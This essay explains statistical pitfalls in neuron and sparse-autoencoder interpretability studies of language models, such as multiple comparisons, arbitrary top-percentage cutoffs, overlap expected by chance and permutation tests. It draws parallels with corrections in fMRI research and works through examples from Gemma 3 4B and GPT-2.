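A large minority of published fMRI studies did not correct for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found that 143 of 490 (29%) had not used a correction. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 presenters had corrected. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, surveyed papers from 2017 and summarised three other surveys, of which Carp (2012) found the highest share of uncorrected papers.

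| fMRI papers surveyed | Number | No correction reported |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2007–2012 (Carp's survey) | 241 | 41% |
| Published 2008, five journals | 490 | 29% |
| Published 2010–2011, six leading journals | 100 | 19% |
| Published 2010–2011, seven leading journals | 814 | 6% |
| Published 2017, 125 journals | 388 | 4% |

Practice probably improved, but less smoothly than the table suggests. Two of the surveys cover the same years, yet their figures differ by a factor of three, presumably because they sampled different papers. An uncorrected result is also not necessarily false, since a strong effect would have passed the corrected threshold anyway.

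A correction also doesn't guarantee a sound result. Of the 388 papers from 2017, 270 tested clusters instead of single voxels. In that method, researchers first apply a cutoff to the voxels, then test whether the surviving clusters are larger than expected by chance. With the usual formulas, far too many false clusters can pass if the first cutoff is laxer than 0.001. Yeung found that 142 of the 270 papers used a laxer cutoff or did not report theirs.

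### The arithmetic for a language model

Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 in total. Suppose a researcher tests whether each neuron responds differently to two kinds of prompt, and none does. On average, 0.05 × 348,160 = 17,408 neurons will pass at p < 0.05, and 348 at p < 0.001. Correlations between neurons do not change these averages, but they make the count vary more from one set of prompts to another.

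The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For $m$ independent tests with no real effects and a cutoff of $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

At a cutoff of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive exceeds one half with 14 tests. With 348,160 tests, a false positive is practically certain even at a cutoff of 0.001.

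The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For Gemma 3 4B, 0.05 / 348,160 is about 1.4 in ten million. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot be greater than the sum of their probabilities:

$$\text{FWER} \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

This holds however the neurons are correlated, and it keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it also causes many real effects to fail the test. The table shows the chance of detecting a neuron with a true difference of 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations, with 240 prompts of each kind.

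| Cutoff | Expected false positives if no neuron has an effect | Chance of detecting d = 0.2 | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 17,408 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| p < 0.001 | 348 | 13% | 98% |
| Bonferroni | 0.05 | 0.1% | 55% |

If 1% of the neurons, about 3,480, have a true difference of 0.2 and the rest have none, a cutoff of 0.001 would select about 460 of these neurons along with 345 false positives. The Bonferroni correction would almost certainly select no false positives, but it would find only three or four of the 3,480. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a compromise that limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons.

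Interpretability researchers can avoid most of this loss of statistical power by adding prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, they would need about 400 prompts of each kind without correction and about 1,900 with Bonferroni correction.

The Bonferroni correction can also be stricter than necessary. Bennett and colleagues point out that neighbouring fMRI voxels share much of their signal, so testing 8,064 voxels gives fewer than 8,064 independent chances of a false positive. The same applies to neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

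### The tests nobody counts

To divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, a researcher has to know how many tests were run, and the number reported in the paper may be too small. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, and a widely used set of sparse autoencoders has a separate dictionary of 24,576 latents for each layer. A researcher might search all 12 dictionaries, try the activations at three token positions, use two sets of prompts and two selection scores, and repeat everything on two other models of similar size.

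| Choice added to the search | Tests so far | Expected to pass p < 0.001 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 24,576 | 25 |
| All 12 dictionaries | 294,912 | 295 |
| Three token positions | 884,736 | 885 |
| Two prompt sets | 1,769,472 | 1,769 |
| Two selection scores | 3,538,944 | 3,539 |
| Three models | 10,616,832 | 10,617 |

If the paper describes only the most striking combination, readers will see 24,576 tests, but a Bonferroni correction for that number would not be enough. With a 5% chance of a false positive in each of the 12 dictionaries, the chance of at least one would be 46% if the dictionaries were independent. Because each layer builds on the one before, they are not independent, and the true figure would be lower but still above 5%.

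Some of these choices are easy to overlook, such as the token position at which researchers measure the effect of ablating one SAE latent. They usually measure it where the latent is most active, but in the data from Noël (2026), *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, a latent was active at a median of 103 tokens. Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point with slightly different settings. For any two of them, the same latent peaked at the same token only 14% of the time. None of the five published papers Noël checked stated which token position it used.

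The choice of score can also change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models, scoring each neuron by its activation times its gradient. Ablating the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the results for the "English" neurons were less clear. A different importance score reversed the asymmetry between the two languages, so a researcher who tried both scores could have published either result.

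Researchers can get chance results without fishing for them. A researcher may run only one analysis, but choose the layer or the prompts after looking at the data. Different data would have led to a different choice, so the analyses the researcher might have run also affect the risk of a false positive. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) traces this idea to work in psychology and statistics by Simmons and colleagues (2011) and by Gelman and Loken (2013), who described a "garden of forking paths". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the measures and cutoffs in advance and reporting every configuration, including those that did not work.

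Trying several settings is harmless, and often useful, when researchers publish all the results. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the top 1% of units for their main analysis of syntax. They repeated it with 0.5% and 5%, and again on the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks, so readers can see whether the findings depend on those choices.

### What neuron and SAE studies do about it

There seems to be no survey of interpretability papers like Carp's for fMRI, so the share that correct for multiple comparisons is unknown. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) comes closest, but it audits ten papers for whether they state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Individual studies vary widely in how they handle multiple comparisons.

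In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61. For each of the 24,576 latents in one dictionary, they tested whether its activation differed between failures and successes. They then applied the strict Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, about 1,229 latents would be expected to pass by chance. With the correction, 146 passed.

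The latent with the largest effect (d = 2.93) was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive unless the object in the sentence was "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. Ablating the latent did not improve accuracy on the 45 prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five different random seeds, this latent had the largest effect only once. The correction worked as intended, since the latent's association with failure in these prompts was far too strong to be due to chance. But it could not show whether the latent caused the failures or only responded to a word that appeared in them.

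*TopoLM* (2024) presents a language model designed so that units with similar functions sit close together, as they do in the brain. It ran the language localizer with 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, and counted a unit as language-selective if it reached p < 0.05 after false discovery rate correction across all layers, so the number of selected units depends on the data. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a similar correction for a chart of selectivity by layer, but they defined the language network as a fixed percentage of units, without a significance test.

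When a claim is about a group of units, the correction depends on the number of groups tested. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares selected sets of neurons with random sets of the same size to see which are better at steering a model towards a concept. The researchers corrected for the 72 concept labels they tested, and 42 of the 43 significant results remained significant.

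In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help to predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. For each of 2,400 unfinished sentences, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the next word and kept the top 5% in each layer. For each part of speech, they then took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in this top 5%. This left 6,623 candidates out of 458,752 neurons. They used a chi-squared test to check whether each candidate appeared unusually often for some parts of speech, and 5,228 passed at p < 0.05. They did not mention any correction for multiple tests.

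If none of the candidates had a preference, about 330 would still pass a valid test, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 5,228 that passed. But the researchers had picked the candidates partly for appearing often with one part of speech, then tested them on the same sentences. This is double dipping, and it makes 5,228 unreliable as a count of grammar neurons. The evidence for the group as a whole is much better. Ablating all 5,228 changed the part of speech of the predicted word 41% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for the same number of random neurons.

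*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares GPT-2 Medium's activations on a Herman Melville story with those on an AI-written imitation. Its methods section sets a Bonferroni cutoff of about one in 100 million, but its abstract reports 27,122 of 32,768 neurons as significant at an uncorrected p < 0.05. The maximum effect size is also inconsistent, at 1.4 in the abstract and 3.12 in a table, so the count deserves little weight.

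*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a result much like the dead salmon scan. The paper tested BERT, an older language model, on 300 film-review sentences after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. Several components of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p < 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons should remove it. The harder cases are effects that pass a correction but also appear in random networks.

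### Why rankings have the same problem

Many studies rank units and keep the highest-scoring ones without calculating p-values. Chance still affects these rankings, because the scores are noisy and the best score expected by luck rises with the number of units. If no unit has an effect and the units are independent, the best z-score among 100 units will typically be about 2.5. Among Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons it will be about 4.6, and among the 10.6 million tests in the example above, about 5.3. A score of 4.6 would have a one-sided p-value of about two in a million for a single neuron chosen in advance, but it is an ordinary result for the highest score in a search through the whole model.

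Keeping a fixed percentage of units does not control how many pass by chance. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and took the 5% of units in each module with the highest t-values, describing them as "significantly" more active for the grammatical ones. If no unit had a preference, the top 5% would be roughly the units with a one-sided p below 0.05, so the rule would be equivalent to an uncorrected test. If many units had strong preferences, the rule could be much stricter than Bonferroni. We cannot tell from the percentage alone which case applies.

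Units can also pass by chance when they are scored by ablation or patching, because researchers estimate those effects from a limited number of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that if someone scans many components and picks the best-looking one, an ordinary confidence interval for its effect will be too optimistic. It suggests the Bonferroni correction as one remedy, which divides the permitted error by the number of components scanned.

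A sparse probe also searches every unit, but it doesn't give each one a p-value. We can check its choices by seeing whether they recur across datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports probes trained to predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B on separate sets of questions. The probe for general trivia selected ten neurons and the probe for biomedical questions selected eight, with four neurons in both sets. Two random draws of those sizes would share 0.0002 neurons on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap. That calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be picked, but a probe may favour neurons with unusually variable activations regardless of the labels. The probe for a third set of questions, based on web searches, selected four neurons, none of which were among the biomedical eight.

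## What does a cutoff such as "the top 1%" decide?

Because AlKhamissi and colleagues kept the top 1% of units, they would have found 1,310 language units in LLaMA-3-8B even if the model's weights had been random. Other researchers keep every unit that passes a p-value or effect-size threshold, which can select anything from none of the units to nearly all of them. The rule therefore limits what a study can claim about how many units are involved.

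### A fixed share sets the number of units

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to only one or two human languages. They gave several LLMs 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron was active in each. After scaling these frequencies to add up to one, they scored each neuron by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

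where $p_k$ is the scaled frequency for language $k$. With seven languages, a neuron active in only one scores 0, a neuron equally active in two scores 0.69, and a neuron equally active in all seven scores 1.95. They kept the lowest 1%, leaving out neurons that were rarely active in any language.

The largest LLaMA-2 model has 2.29 million neurons, so a top-1% cutoff labels around 23,000 of them language-specific. The cutoff sets this number but not where the neurons are. About 7,000 were in the second layer, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. When GPT-4 graded the model's French answers out of 10, they scored 4.19 normally, 4.22 with random neurons switched off, and 2.50 with the French neurons switched off. This shows that losing a small share of neurons can badly damage the model's performance in a language, but it doesn't show that the other 99% are not language-specific.

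Later papers kept the entropy score but changed the percentage of neurons selected. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) used values from 1% to 5%, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) used 5%. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a new score but still selects a fixed percentage, because the scores vary between models. This is a reasonable way to adapt to each model, but it cannot show whether one model has more specialised neurons than another. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the 1% rule can also label a neuron language-specific when several languages share it.

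In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) set the number of neurons more directly. They looked for neurons in BERT that express facts such as the capital of Ireland. For each prompt, they kept neurons that contributed at least 20% as much to the answer as the top neuron. They then kept only neurons that passed this test for a minimum share of the prompts about the same fact, starting at 70% and adjusting the share until the average fact had two to five neurons. The final average of 4.13 is therefore not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

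Fixing the number of neurons did allow a fair comparison between methods. Dai and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone and adjusted that method to select a similar number, 3.96 per fact. Suppressing the neurons chosen by their own method lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while suppressing those chosen by activation lowered it by 1.5%.

### With enough text, nearly every unit is significant

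A p-value cutoff lets the number of units vary, but the number depends heavily on the amount of data. For a small correlation $r$ between a unit's activation and some property of the text, measured on $n$ independent tokens,

$$z \approx r\sqrt{n}.$$

With a million tokens, a correlation of 0.01 between a property and a unit's activation gives z = 10, which passes any commonly used cutoff. Yet the property accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the unit's activation (0.01² = 0.0001).

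Suppose the true correlations across a model's neurons follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, so hardly any exceed 0.08. The table shows how many neurons would pass. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction for the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

| Independent tokens | Smallest correlation with p < 0.001 | Neurons with p < 0.001 | Neurons passing Bonferroni |
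|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0.15 | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.0033 | 87% | 79% |
| 100 million | 0.0003 | 99% | 98% |

The neurons are the same in every row, but a researcher with 480 tokens might describe the property as highly localized, while one with 100 million might describe it as spread across the whole network. Correcting for multiple tests does not help much, because most of these correlations are real but tiny.

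Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the formula overstates z if they are counted as though they were. If the property belongs to whole documents, such as their language or topic, the number of documents is a better guide to the sample size. But it is easy to run an LLM on a million documents, so the sample can still be very large.

Neuroscientists have seen the same thing in the brain. Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012), in *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, had a few people repeat a simple visual task. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* reports that they collected 100 scanner runs per person and varied the number they analysed. With the usual five to ten runs, only a small part of the brain seemed active. The active area kept growing as they added runs, and with all the data, over 95% of the brain followed the timing of the task. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues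 concluded that fMRI maps look sparse because of noise and overly rigid models of the response, not because brain function is localized.

*RACE* (2026) estimates how consistently neurons in an LLM behave. Tightening its confidence level from 0.05 to 0.001 reduced the share of neurons that passed from 82% to 62%, but the top 1% stayed largely the same because the confidence level had little effect on the ranking of the best candidates.

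### A minimum effect size needs a reason

Researchers can avoid both problems by requiring an effect of a certain size. More data then makes the estimate more precise without lowering the required size, and if no unit has a large enough effect, the correct result is to select none. The difficulty is deciding how large the effect must be.

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced an early and well-known use of such a cutoff for image classifiers. The method compares where a unit is active in an image with where people have labelled a concept, such as a lamp. It treats a unit as active wherever its activation is in the top 0.5% of its own values. It then divides the area where the activity and the label overlap by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). A unit counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

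If the two areas are equally large, a ratio of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cutoff surprisingly low, criticizes the lack of explanation for it, and notes that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30. Still, a ratio of 0.04 can be far above chance. If a concept covered 1% of the image area and a unit's activity were unrelated to it, the ratio would be only about 0.003. A unit that passes the cutoff for lamps is therefore probably related to them, but calling it a "lamp detector" may be too strong.

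*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, defends the cutoff by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. This supports a claim that one network has more detectors than another, but not any particular count. It also does not cover the other cutoff, the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lowered the activation cutoff for 100 random units and found that more of them received colour labels and fewer received object labels.

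A good reason for a cutoff connects its value to the claim. For the entropy score, a researcher could require a value below 0.69, the score of a neuron equally active in two languages. Instead, papers often reuse each other's cutoffs. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) used 0.1 times the highest contribution, a "default threshold" taken from earlier work, whereas Dai and colleagues had used 0.2 times. Such a cutoff also depends on a single neuron, so if the top neuron contributed twice as much, the cutoff would double for every other neuron.

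### How p < 0.001 became a convention in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued about inherited cutoffs for much longer. Many used p < 0.001 without correcting for multiple comparisons, often with a minimum cluster of 10 voxels. In *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) suspected that this cutoff had become an arbitrary convention, like p < 0.05 elsewhere in science. Researchers often justified the rule with a 1995 simulation, but that simulation covered only flat slices, not a three-dimensional brain. When two teams calculated the minimum cluster size for their own data, one needed 10 voxels and the other needed 81.

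Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) made the opposing case in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, arguing that the field had become so worried about false positives that it was missing real effects. They thought strict cutoffs favoured large effects, and therefore favoured research on seeing and moving over research on thought and emotion. They recommended a cutoff of p < 0.005 with at least 10 voxels and expected later studies to weed out the false positives.

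A strict cutoff can miss much of the true signal. In a simulation by Bennett and colleagues, an uncorrected test detected 80% of the true signal and a Bonferroni-corrected test only 16%. In an example from Yarkoni (2011), activity in half the brain has a correlation of 0.3 with some trait. A small study with a strict cutoff might detect this correlation in fewer than 2% of voxels, where it would appear to be about 0.75. Readers would conclude that one small region is strongly related to the trait, when half the brain is weakly related to it.

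Bennett and colleagues doubted that later studies would remove the false positives, because failures to replicate are hard to publish. For example, Miller's scans of people with false memories showed nothing after correction, and he never published them, while another group published uncorrected results from a similar study in a major journal. Bennett and colleagues also pointed out that researchers who want to miss fewer effects can choose a looser error rate and report it.

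Lieberman and Cunningham were right about missed effects, but their recommended cutoff became another default. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found 152 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited Lieberman and Cunningham to justify a cutoff. Only 30 used one of the recommended cutoffs. Another 78 used other uncorrected cutoffs, and 51 of those gave no reason for the change.

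Some neuroscientists now recommend showing the results below the cutoff too. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests outlining the voxels that pass and letting the others fade as their statistics get weaker. In one of its examples, the usual map shows a single active region on the right side of the brain, while the full map also shows a weaker response in the same place on the left.

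Taylor and colleagues also revisited a project in which about 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data. The teams' maps looked very different after each team applied a cutoff, and many people cite the project as evidence that fMRI results are unreliable. But most of the maps without cutoffs were similar, differing mainly in how strong the effects were. In another test, Taylor and colleagues removed participants one at a time from a group of 47. Removing one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25% at one step and increased it by 18% at another, while the full maps barely changed. *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg*, a review of methods for showing results below the cutoff, suggests that the practice is still uncommon.

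### A study of grammar at three cutoffs

Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not publish full score distributions, but they repeated their main analyses of English syntax with three cutoffs for the percentage of units selected. One of the conclusions they checked was that the selected units respond consistently. They split the 1,000 sentence pairs for each point of grammar in half and used each half to select the top 1% of units. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units.

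They also ran the procedure on noise by taking only grammatical sentences and labelling half of them "ungrammatical". The rule still selected 1% of units each time, but the sets selected from the two halves of the data shared only 1.03% of their units, about what random draws would give. Comparing two selections can therefore show that there is nothing to find, which a single selection of a fixed share cannot.

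Another conclusion was that the model needs these units to judge grammar. The cutoff made a big difference here. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, across seven models.

| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random ones at every cutoff, but at 5%, random units accounted for more than half as much damage as selected ones. The type of ablation mattered about as much as the cutoff. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced 1% of activations with an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones.

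Their most interesting conclusion is that different tests of agreement, the rule that words must match (as in "these dogs" or "the dogs bark"), share units. Tests of agreement between a determiner and a noun shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for subjects and verbs and 23% for words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Units also overlapped by 15% to 23% across these three kinds of agreement, but only by 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar. Many other categories in the benchmark, such as quantifiers, had little overlap even among their own tests. The high overlap within each kind of agreement also appeared with cutoffs of 0.5% and 5%.

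The shared units may not be specific to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units that responded when a noun or verb was swapped for another that changed the sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement sets, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, which was 15%.

The comparisons between languages use only the 1% cutoff. In the Gemma model, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10%, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

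Repeating the analysis at several cutoffs can show that a conclusion does not depend on one arbitrary number. It is weaker evidence than three separate experiments, because the top 5% includes the top 1%, which includes the top 0.5%, and any problem with the sentences or the score affects all three. It also cannot show how many units the model uses for agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a top percentage may miss grammar that the model spreads over many units.

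### Larger sets overlap more

Overlap figures are hard to compare across cutoffs because larger sets share more units by chance. If someone draws two sets of $a$ and $b$ units at random from a network of $N$ units, each unit in the first set has a probability of $b/N$ of being in the second. The expected number of shared units is therefore

$$\frac{a \times b}{N}.$$

The Gemma model in the grammar study has 34 × 2,560 = 87,040 units. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

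| Share selected | Units in each set | Shared by chance | Shared, as a percentage of each set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 435 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 870 | 9 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,352 | 218 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 8,704 | 870 | 10% | 5.3% |

The 2.2% overlap between Chinese and English is about 19 units, compared with nine expected by chance. With a 5% cutoff, a 2.2% overlap would be less than half the overlap expected by chance.

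Chance overlap can also hide a real difference. Say two language tasks always share 50 important units, while a language task and a physics task share 10, and the rest of each set is random. If the researcher keeps the top 0.1% (87 units), the overlaps are about 50 and 10, a ratio of five to one. With the top 5%, they are about 263 and 227, a ratio of 1.2 to one, although each pair still shares the same number of important units.

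Han and colleagues saw a similar decline in their study of 46 tasks. Tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains when they kept the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much with the top 5%. The difference remained highly significant at all four cutoffs they tried. They attribute the decline partly to the larger sets including less specialised neurons, but note that some of it is mathematical. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance would help separate these two causes.

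A small overlap can also be well above chance. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) scored neurons in medical LLMs in two ways and compared the top neurons from each. In one model, BioMistral, the two top-50 lists shared one neuron (a Jaccard similarity of 1%), and the two top-500 lists shared 45 (4.7%). If the scores covered 400,000 neurons, two unrelated top-500 lists would share less than one neuron on average. The two scores would then be related, even though they mostly pick different neurons.

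### Alternatives to a single cutoff

One option is to plot the result over many cutoffs. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) ranks neurons by how strongly they respond across varied prompts, then switches off a growing fraction of them, starting from the top. If the damage comes mostly from the first few neurons, the damage curve rises steeply and then flattens. A second curve for randomly chosen neurons shows the fraction at which ablation starts to harm the model in general.

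*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested eight set sizes, from 5 to 100 neurons, for judgements of toxicity and sentiment. Switching off the top 10 neurons hurt performance on the task but barely affected answers to general science questions. With 30 or more neurons, switching off even random sets substantially hurt performance on the science questions. The researchers therefore used 10 in their later experiments. This is a sensible choice, but they picked 10 because it gave a clean separation, so that separation is not independent evidence that the neurons are specific to the task.

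Some cutoffs are part of a score's definition, so curves don't show the effect of every choice. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counted SAE latents in GPT-2 small that respond mainly to a single token. It found 219 using each latent's top five activating tokens and 164 using the top ten.

Researchers can also publish every unit's score, the equivalent of a brain map without a cutoff. The file would be small, about 1.4 megabytes for all the neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Readers could then apply their own cutoffs and see whether a gap separates the top 1% from the other units or the scores decline smoothly.

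The remaining option is to fix the cutoff before seeing the results. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical LLMs, set its cutoffs on separate validation data. It based one of them, −0.005, on the noise from ablating random neurons, and the ranking of the models was the same with four other values between −0.001 and −0.01. The study also reports that this cutoff had little meaning in the original models, where the effects were no larger than the noise. In the six fine-tuned models, the effects were about 100 times larger than the noise.

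Fixing a cutoff in advance prevents researchers from choosing the value that gives the best result, but the cutoff may still be a poor one.

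## What should chance look like?

Judging a selection score requires knowing what scores the same search would produce if no unit had an effect. Those scores form the null distribution. The simplest way to get this distribution is from a formula, such as the bell curve that a z-score follows when there is no effect. But a formula can be wrong if its assumptions about the data don't hold. When researchers tested a popular one on real brain scans, it gave false findings in up to 60% of analyses instead of the intended 5%.

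A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. It needs fewer assumptions, but the researcher still has to decide what to shuffle, and a poor choice can make almost any result look significant.

### Shuffling the labels

In the language localizer, every stimulus has a label, "sentence" or "non-word". If a unit does not distinguish between the two, the labels are arbitrary as far as that unit is concerned, and shuffling them should give scores much like the real one. The test works like this:

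1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the stimuli, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Run the whole analysis again with the shuffled labels and record the result, $T_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled results.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 11 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p = 12/1,000 = 0.012. The extra 1 stands for the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. It also means that p can never be zero, and that 999 shuffles cannot give a value below 0.001. (There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to split 480 stimuli into two equal groups, so nobody tries them all.)

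The result can be one unit's t-value, a probe's accuracy, or the number of units that pass a cutoff. The researcher does not need to know how the result should be distributed.

The "whole analysis" in step 3 includes selecting the units. In the earlier example of 10,000 units with no real effect, the top 100 appeared to have an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations. Suppose a researcher keeps those 100 units and shuffles the labels only when measuring their effect. The shuffled effects will be close to zero, and 999 shuffles will give p = 0.001. If the researcher instead picks a new top 100 after each shuffle, the shuffled effects will also be about 0.38, so the real result will not stand out.

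Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, used simulated health studies to compare a shuffle test that refits only the winning method with one that repeats the whole search. Each study had 40 people, whose sensor readings were unrelated to their diagnosis. The analysis tried eight ways of predicting the diagnosis and kept the most accurate, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When Alve shuffled the diagnosis labels and refitted only the winning method, the shuffled results averaged 0.479. When each shuffle repeated the search over all eight methods, they averaged 0.557. The first test found a nonexistent effect in 24% of the simulated studies, and the second in 4%. Those percentages are rough because they come from only 25 to 30 studies, but the gap was smaller with four methods and disappeared with one, when there was nothing to select.

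A permutation test accounts only for the choices that the researcher repeats in every shuffle. If a researcher chose layer 14 last month after looking at the same prompts, the code won't repeat that choice, so the test won't account for it. Alve notes that only preregistration or new data can deal with such choices.

### Which labels can trade places?

The test assumes that if there were no effect, every shuffled arrangement would have been as likely as the real one. This assumption is called exchangeability. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the condition that rearranging the data does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence and does not require the data to be normally distributed.

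Successive fMRI scans of one person are not exchangeable, because the signal at any moment resembles the signal a few seconds earlier. In group studies, researchers therefore shuffle people instead of scans. Separate prompts to an LLM are much easier to shuffle because they do not affect one another. Tokens within a document, however, are not independent. If a researcher records 1,000 tokens from each of 40 documents and the labels apply to whole documents, each document's 1,000 tokens must share one label in every shuffle.

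Ignoring this can produce many false positives. In another of Alve's simulations, each person contributed between 8 and 30 similar recordings. A test that treated the recordings as independent found a nonexistent effect 70% to 80% of the time, and adding more people did not lower that rate. Shuffling whole people, with each person's recordings kept together, brought it down to between 2.5% and 10%.

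Sometimes the design allows only certain swaps. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, so the natural shuffle is to swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Winkler and colleagues call such groups exchangeability blocks. The choice of blocks can change what a test detects. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, one SAE latent responded to prompts about "the keys", most of which GPT-2 small got wrong. If the researchers shuffled success and failure across all the prompts, the latent would look strongly related to failure. If they shuffled only among prompts with the same object, the number of failures among the "keys" prompts would stay the same, so a latent that only marked the word would get the same score in every shuffle, and p would be 1.

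Other differences between the conditions, which statisticians call nuisance variables, cause similar trouble. Winkler and colleagues give the example of comparing men and women when age also affects the measurement. Even if sex has no effect, measurements from a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old are not interchangeable. For an LLM, the nuisance variable might be the number of tokens in a prompt. One of the methods they recommend, the Freedman–Lane procedure, predicts each measurement from the nuisance variable alone. It then shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and repeats the full analysis. The procedure is approximate, but it kept false positives close to the intended rate in their simulations.

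### One cutoff for all the units

Testing units one at a time with shuffled labels still leaves the problem of multiple comparisons. For the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the Bonferroni cutoff is about 1.4 in ten million. The smallest p-value $B$ shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so reaching that cutoff would take almost seven million shuffles.

Neuroimaging researchers avoid this with the maximum statistic, which Nichols and Holmes (2002) explain in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*. After each shuffle, the researcher scores all the units but records only the highest score. After 999 shuffles, a unit passes if its real score is higher than about 95% of the recorded scores.

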